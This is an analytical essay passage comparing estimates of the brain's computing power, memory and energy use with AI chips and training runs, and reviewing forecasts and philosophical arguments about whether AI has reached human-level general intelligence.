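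The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to match the brain, though people often quote it as the brain's own speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough to carry the same traffic, but not that the steel bridge contains 100,000 bricks or that a cleverer builder couldn't manage with 50,000.

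People do arithmetic far more slowly than their brains pass signals. A person who takes half a minute to work out 23 × 47 completes one multiplication while, by Carlsmith's figures, between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^16 spikes arrive at synapses in the brain. Nobody can use those spikes to do 10^15 sums a second. A computer with that speed also needs a suitable program before it can do anything a brain can do, and training the program may take far more computation than running it.

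### Current chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and uses up to 700 watts. This table shows what it would take to reach various estimates for the brain, assuming that every chip works at full speed, which rarely happens in practice:

| FLOP/s needed | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1/100 of one | 7 watts |
| 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts |
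| 10^17 | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 700 megawatts |

Whether the chip is more efficient than the brain, which uses 20 watts, therefore depends on which estimate is right. Newer chips are faster. Nvidia's Rubin, announced in January 2026, can perform 5 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, although these are too imprecise for many calculations.

Olin-Ammentorp avoids choosing between estimates by counting each signal at a synapse as one operation. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion of these operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fall below the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach it. The comparison favours the chips if a signal at a synapse does more work than one multiplication.

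He also compares how much energy brains and language models use per word. At 200 words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. The 12 language models he examined used less than that on Nvidia's chips. He attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, even though the brain is also seeing, balancing and keeping the body alive, on the grounds that a person can't switch those jobs off.

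The models achieve this only by serving many users at once, because the chips compute much faster than they can fetch data. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second from its main memory. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 10 gigabytes, so the chip can read the whole model 330 times a second. If it produces one token per reading, it performs 330 × 2 × 10^10 = 6.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1% of its capacity. Chips therefore process many users' requests in a batch, using each parameter for all of them before fetching the next. This saves energy, but each user waits longer for a reply.

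The brain stores information in the same synapses that process signals, so it doesn't have to fetch that information from elsewhere. If each spike that reaches a synapse counts as reading 4.7 bits, the brain reads between 6 and 590 terabytes per second, or about 2 to 180 times as much as an H100. Christiano instead estimated what neurons send one another, and by that measure the H100 is about 30 times faster than the brain. The two results differ because a neuron sends one spike to thousands of synapses, and each synapse responds according to its own strength.

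Learning takes the machines much more energy. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that training a model with 10 billion parameters uses about as much energy as a human body does in 25 years, during which the person also learns to walk, cook and recognise friends. At 100 watts, that is roughly 22 megawatt-hours.

Each chip also has far less memory than the brain may have. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could store 59 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so it would take about 740 H100s to hold that much. Together, those chips could perform 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range, and would use about 500 kilowatts.

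## What claims of parity between people and AI rest on

Chips that matched the brain's memory and FLOP/s would still need a program, but forecasters have often treated the hardware as the hard part and expected the program to follow.

### Dates drawn from brain hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900 and concluded that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s, using his retina-based figure of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain. He checked that figure against chess. By his reckoning, Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's power and played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a weak check, because he had no independent measure of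 that efficiency and might have found a tenth or a hundredth just as plausible.

The price forecast was close. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, for $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money. It performs roughly 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure if one instruction counts as one FLOP. But the card alone doesn't give its buyer a machine with human abilities.

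An earlier forecast of Moravec's shows the gap more plainly. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, which did not happen. Yet he got the growth in processing power almost exactly right, according to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, which summarises a later dispute about such forecasts.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would roughly equal the brain and computers would routinely pass the Turing test. AGIRecord, a website that scores predictions about AI, counts this as wrong because no system routinely passed the test in 2019. Whether the hardware prediction was right depends on the estimate of the brain's capacity. Kurzweil put it at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and a graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2019 managed around 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. His prediction was therefore wrong by a factor of about 2,000 on his own estimate,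 but right on the lowest of Carlsmith's estimates.

Kurzweil also predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029 and show it by passing a Turing test, for which he set detailed rules in 2002, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*. That forecast may prove more accurate. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in a 2025 study there, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. However, those conversations lasted five minutes, and Kurzweil's rules require two-hour interviews.

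Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report of 2020, also written for Open Philanthropy, added the step that the older forecasts lacked. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. Her estimates of the training cost started from quantities in biology, including the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the resulting dates:

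| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would bring large gains, but considers a date around the 2050s no longer plausible. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that estimating the computation required was the hard part of the forecast and that she got it seriously wrong. A median can't be refuted before its year arrives, and her forecast allowed for an early result by giving an 18% chance by 2036. But the critics have a good point, because the conservative and aggressive medians are 50 years apart, which suggests that the biological quantities do not narrowly determine how much computation training requires.

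### Thirty years of brain time

One of Cotra's starting points makes for a simple comparison between a person and a model. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure for the brain:

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

His wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. An online discussion started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training, and that the company's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

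A model trained with 10^26 operations has used as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years at the top of Carlsmith's range of estimates, 100 times as much at the middle, and 10,000 times as much at the bottom. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's work, which may be far from the amount the brain performs, and the 30-year totals carry the same uncertainty. These ratios therefore don't establish that we should expect parity or that machines learn wastefully.

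The amount of computation needed to train a machine also depends on the date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years. Training would have gone from 100 times the computation of a human upbringing to the same amount, although the model's resemblance to a person would not have changed.

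Moravec also pointed out that each animal has to learn for itself, while a trained program can be copied. By the central estimate, a person has used 10^24 operations by age 30, so a hundred 30-year-olds have together used 10^26. A model trained with 10^26 operations can be run as any number of copies without repeating the training. With more than a hundred copies, the training operations per copy are fewer than the operations each person has used.

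### Whether evolution counts as training

A newborn brain is the product of a very long process, and some people think a fair comparison should include it. Cotra estimated the cost of evolution by multiplying a typical number of animals alive at once by the computing power of a very small nervous system and by the time since nervous systems appeared:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

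Including evolution raises the total computation behind human learning by a factor of 10^17, from a hundredth of a model's total to a million billion times the model's total.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on. Moravec noted that the few hundred million bits in an insect's genome are enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, but the few billion bits in a human genome are too few to do this for 100 billion neurons. Most of the detail in a human brain must therefore come from general rules of growth and from learning. This makes evolution a poor match for the training of a language model, which sets every parameter individually. But a small result, such as a good chess move, can take an enormous search to find, so the size of the genome does not show that evolution needed little search to produce it.

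Most of the 10^41 operations probably contributed very little information to evolution, though. A worm's nervous system works all its life, but natural selection responds only to how many offspring the worm leaves.

It seems fairest to count both human evolution and what came before the model, or to count neither. The 10^26 operations leave out the developer's failed experiments and the brains of the people who wrote the training text. This history belongs in the total only if the question is how hard it is to produce intelligence from nothing, and it can be left out if the question is how efficiently a child learns.

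### Brains as a unit

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, from May 2026, measures the world's computing power in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s each. It estimates that the hardware available for machine learning in 2024 could perform 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Using Carlsmith's range for the brain instead of the single figure widens the result to between 18,000 and 1.1 billion.

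The paper warns that its unit is a rough yardstick and not a claim about minds. Yet it describes a civilisation that spends 1% of a planet's solar energy on computing as having "one digital mind per inhabitant". Horsepower doesn't cause this confusion, because nobody expects a car to have a horse's other abilities. Brain-equivalents are easier to mistake for minds because many readers already suspect that a fast enough computer would be one, although a chip running at 10^16 FLOP/s may just be calculating tomorrow's weather.

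### The case from behaviour

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Their argument does not mention neurons. They define general intelligence as competence in many fields (breadth) with strong performance in each (depth). They argue that it does not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either.

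Those who claim parity reason about AI as people reason about one another. People infer that a colleague understands from her conversation and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head, and no single test decides the matter. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. By this reasoning, if a system does well on many different tasks, and general intelligence explains this better than any alternative, one should accept that the system has general intelligence.

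Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in the argument for parity. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The middle tier is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues argued that leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much less evidence.

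The comment also answers a series of objections, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models don't set their own goals | Neither would an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked, and people would call it intelligent |
| Models have no body | People would credit an alien who spoke only by radio, and Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
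| Models have no inner picture of the world | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different |
| Models state falsehoods confidently | So do people, who have false memories and illusions |
| Models need far more examples than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equal who took one |

The answer about falsehoods shows that something intelligent can still make errors, but a commenter on the site replied that human experts, unlike models, can usually say where their knowledge is shaky. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's stated confidence with its actual errors. The chess answer treats intelligence as the skill someone ends up with. Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring skill, so by his definition the slower learner may well be less intelligent.

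Will Conner, another commenter, objected to the example of Hawking, who had a body and set his own goals throughout his life. Daniel Story found a shift in the definition used by Chen and colleagues, who start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but treat the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans. A standard based on what humans can do can hardly be unfair for favouring them. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task, though the unconscious computation behind reaching and balancing makes it hard to separate cognitive tasks from bodily ones. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself and criticises the argument for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

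### Whether people and models are comparable black boxes

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same site, objected to the inference with an old example. A big enough table of ready-made answers could supply a suitable reply at every point in any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table couldn't exist, because covering every 100-character message made of 26 letters and a space would take 27^100 ≈ 10^143 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. He is right that the table refutes any definition of intelligence as output alone, but it is a much weaker objection to an inference about real machines, none of which can work that way.

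His other, stronger objection is that what people know about the source of a behaviour should affect what they conclude from it. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but would be foolish to trust a glance after learning that manufacturers were making convincing fakes.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone who understands a subject has a 90% chance of passing an exam, someone who doesn't has a 1% chance, and the two cases are equally likely beforehand. A pass then makes understanding 99% likely. Now suppose the candidate is a model that may have met the questions in training, so that it would pass half the time without understanding. The same pass makes understanding only 64% likely:

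0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01) = 0.99
0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64

Maudlin's point makes familiar exams weaker evidence. It applies less to solutions to previously unsolved problems, because the training text can't have contained the answers. Such solutions still wouldn't be enough for Maudlin, because he thinks intelligence requires a process suitably similar to the human one. Chen and colleagues deny this, and no test result can settle the disagreement.

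In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply later printed in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. He argues that only the human mind is a black box, because engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. In his view, this principle is enough to explain what a model does, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation.

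But next-token prediction describes the task a model is trained on, not how the model succeeds at it. To predict the next line of a correct proof, a system has to get the proof right somehow. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment with three others, admits in Johnson's article that the people who built these capable systems can't explain why their efforts worked.

Vannacci's own test has a worse problem, because no computer could pass it. He would accept artificial general intelligence only on evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour, but a computer's mechanism always does. By the same reasoning, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The part of his objection that still holds is close to Maudlin's. Models learn from human writing, so imitation has to be ruled out as an explanation of their behaviour,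 which is seldom necessary for a person.

### Intelligence as something people do together

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) call the comparison a category error. They argue that human intelligence belongs mainly to groups. Scientists depend on shared methods and on each other's criticism, and everyone depends on a language shaped by thousands of years of conversation. Thinking also develops through the body, from touch, movement and imitation in infancy. Models have none of this, and the text they learn from covers little of humanity, because about 80% of online content is in ten languages while people speak more than 7,000.

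They are right about how much of human achievement is collective, and a single person is the wrong reference for an exam that spans a hundred fields. The choice of reference therefore matters, but the comparison can still be valid. A hospital deciding who reads its scans has good reason to compare a program with a radiologist. Her skill depends on her teachers and textbooks, but the hospital can still test it by giving her scans to read.

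Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI systems process information in isolation and cannot cooperate. This was already doubtful when they wrote, and developers now run large teams of models that divide up a job and check each other's work. It is harder to tell whether such teams negotiate meaning or share moral reasoning, as human groups do. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger assert that they don't, but offer no way to test this.

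### Famous proofs and failed office work

By the end of 2026, AI had produced results that fit the highest of the three tiers. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Understanding AI* covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. Computers have checked both proofs line by line.

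Yet in the same autumn, leading models failed METR's test-design task and Epoch AI's office tasks.

The method behind Epoch AI's capability index, which Ho and colleagues describe, shows why these results are hard to put on one scale. Like the Rasch model for people, it gives each AI model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, and the gap between them determines the expected score. Suppose the difficulties came from human experience. The Riemann hypothesis, which defeated everyone for 167 years, might get a 5 and a competent employee's task a 1. A system with a capability of 5 has an even chance at the hypothesis and should do the office task 98% of the time:

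1 / (1 + e^(1 − 5)) = 0.98

The models failed the office tasks, so the scale is wrong for them. One could instead estimate the difficulties from the models' own results, as Ho and colleagues do. The office tasks would then rank as harder than the Riemann hypothesis, and the scale would fit the models but no longer measure difficulty for people. This is an extreme failure of measurement invariance, in which the questions' order of difficulty is reversed between the two groups.

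The contrast is easy to overstate, for three reasons. Alpöge guided the early part of the work, so the proof shows what a mathematician and a model can do together. A proof needs to succeed only once, and the failed attempts are discarded, whereas an employer cares about every attempt. Finally, a proof is either right or wrong, while METR and Epoch AI relied on their staff's judgment, which may have been strict.

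People's abilities are uneven too. A great mathematician may be hopeless at running a meeting, and someone with severe amnesia can still reason well. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with such conditions and did not think the deficits ruled out general intelligence. Chen and colleagues never claimed that models can do everything, so uneven abilities are no argument against them. Such unevenness is, however, a reason not to infer from the proofs that models must also be able to do easier jobs.

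Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes a more careful version of that inference. AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers persuaded him that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument depends on how much of AI research resembles mathematics. Making a program run faster resembles it, because anyone can time the result. Deciding which experiment is worth running is closer to the test-design task that the models failed. METR wrote in a November title that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure", so outsiders may find it hard to tell when models can do such work.

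Arguments based on what machines can't do also go out of date as machines improve. Early chatbots couldn't do arithmetic, and critics who relied on that needed a different argument once later ones could. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people drop a skill from the definition once machines have it, as they did with chess after Deep Blue. Sometimes the change is justified, because the machine's success reveals something new about the test. When people chose chess as a test of thinking, they didn't know that a machine could win at it and do nothing else, as Deep Blue showed.

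### One system, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) applies this problem to the typical claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement and examines what each implies about the claim, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Verdict |
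|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Doing most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers on a large scale |
| Place on Google DeepMind's ladder of levels | "Emerging AGI", the first rung |
| Matching a well-educated adult on every broad ability | No |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No |
| Nothing measurable, because the term reflects values | Declines to answer |

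The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the phrase "well-educated adult". Under the performance definition, a system has to beat that adult on a list of tasks, which the person making the claim can choose. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same adult in their CHC-based score but require a match on every ability, so a system that scores zero on memory fails. Because both standards refer to the same adult, a claim that meets only the looser one can sound as credible as one that meets the stricter one.

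A defender can reply that the strict definitions use the wrong standard, since a system that does most of an educated adult's paid work hardly needs the adult's kind of memory. The paper accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to use, but says its supporters should make it openly and declare what they stand to gain. It also rates each definition on criteria such as whether it specifies a test and the humans it refers to. One person made all the ratings, so they illustrate the procedure more than they show how well it works.

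The paper concludes that more evidence about AI's abilities can't settle the dispute by itself. That is true of the choice between definitions, but under a single definition, new evidence can change the answer quickly. The "no" for learning new skills rested on ARC-AGI-2, where the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on it, although competition entries had to run on limited hardware. If a system passed the test for every definition in the table that has one, the choice between those definitions would matter much less.

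### The argument that experience would not fit

Storage estimates have also been used to argue against parity. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, claims to prove that a lifetime of conscious experience contains more information than the brain could hold if it worked like an ordinary computer.

Knight first estimates how many bits it takes to describe what a person senses in one moment:

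| Sense | Bits per moment |
|---|---|
| Sight | 25,000 |
| Hearing | 320 |
| Smell and taste | 80 |
| Touch | 150,000 |

He rounds the total of about 175,000 up to 200,000. People can tell apart about 15 moments a second, which makes 47.3 billion in 100 years:

needed: 47.3 × 10^9 moments × 200,000 bits = 9.46 × 10^15 bits
available: 86 × 10^9 neurons × 7,000 synapses × 4.7 bits = 2.8 × 10^15 bits

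A lifetime of experience would thus need 3.4 times the space available. Knight calls the estimate conservative, but the result depends on how he treats touch. He starts with a high-definition image of 50 million bits and compresses it by a factor of about 2,000, because much of a picture is repetitive or too fine to notice. He also compresses sound, but not touch, although most of a person's skin feels much the same from one moment to the next. Compressing touch just tenfold would reduce the lifetime total to 1.9 × 10^15 bits, which would fit.

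Better figures for touch would not save or defeat the argument, because its main problem is the premise that the brain must hold the whole record. Knight defends this premise with the example of a woman tasting red wine. If she was already drinking red, she thinks nothing of it, but if her last sip was white, she is startled. Her experience depends on what came before as well as on what she senses now. Knight infers that describing her experience requires the bits from both moments and, by extension, from every moment since birth, whether or not she remembers them.

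Something can depend on a large amount of information without containing it. If someone tosses a coin a million times and keeps track only of whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, the final record depends on every toss, because changing any one of them would change it. Yet the record takes up only 1 bit. A bank balance also reflects every payment ever made without listing them. To be startled by the red wine, the woman needs to have retained only the fact that her last sip was white.

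In general, a system can carry its past in a summary of fixed size and update it at each moment:

new state = some function of (old state, present input)

The number of bits needed to specify the state depends on how many states are possible, and many different histories can lead to the same state. Knight's total would be right only if every difference between two lives, even one lasting a fifteenth of a second in childhood, permanently affected experience. He gives no evidence for this, and memory experiments suggest that people quickly lose most such detail. He cites Thomas Landauer to support his capacity figures, but gives Landauer's estimate of lifetime memory as 10^13 to 10^14 bits, when it was about 10^9.

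Knight's reasoning also leads to the strange conclusion that the brain could be a digital computer only until about the age of 29. At 200,000 bits a moment, a person gathers about 9.5 × 10^13 bits a year and would fill the available 2.8 × 10^15 bits in just under 30 years.

Knight sees three ways to resolve this problem: consciousness comes partly from outside the brain, the brain uses some non-classical process such as quantum computing, or the estimates of the brain's capacity are much too low. Quantum storage would not obviously help, because Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can read more than n bits from n quantum bits. Rejecting the premise is simpler than any of these.

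Even if Knight were right about everything, his argument would limit only what a brain with the capacity currently estimated for it could do as a digital computer, and not what machines could do, since their owners can buy more storage. The 9.46 × 10^15 bits that he says a lifetime requires would fit on about 40 hard disks of 30 terabytes each.
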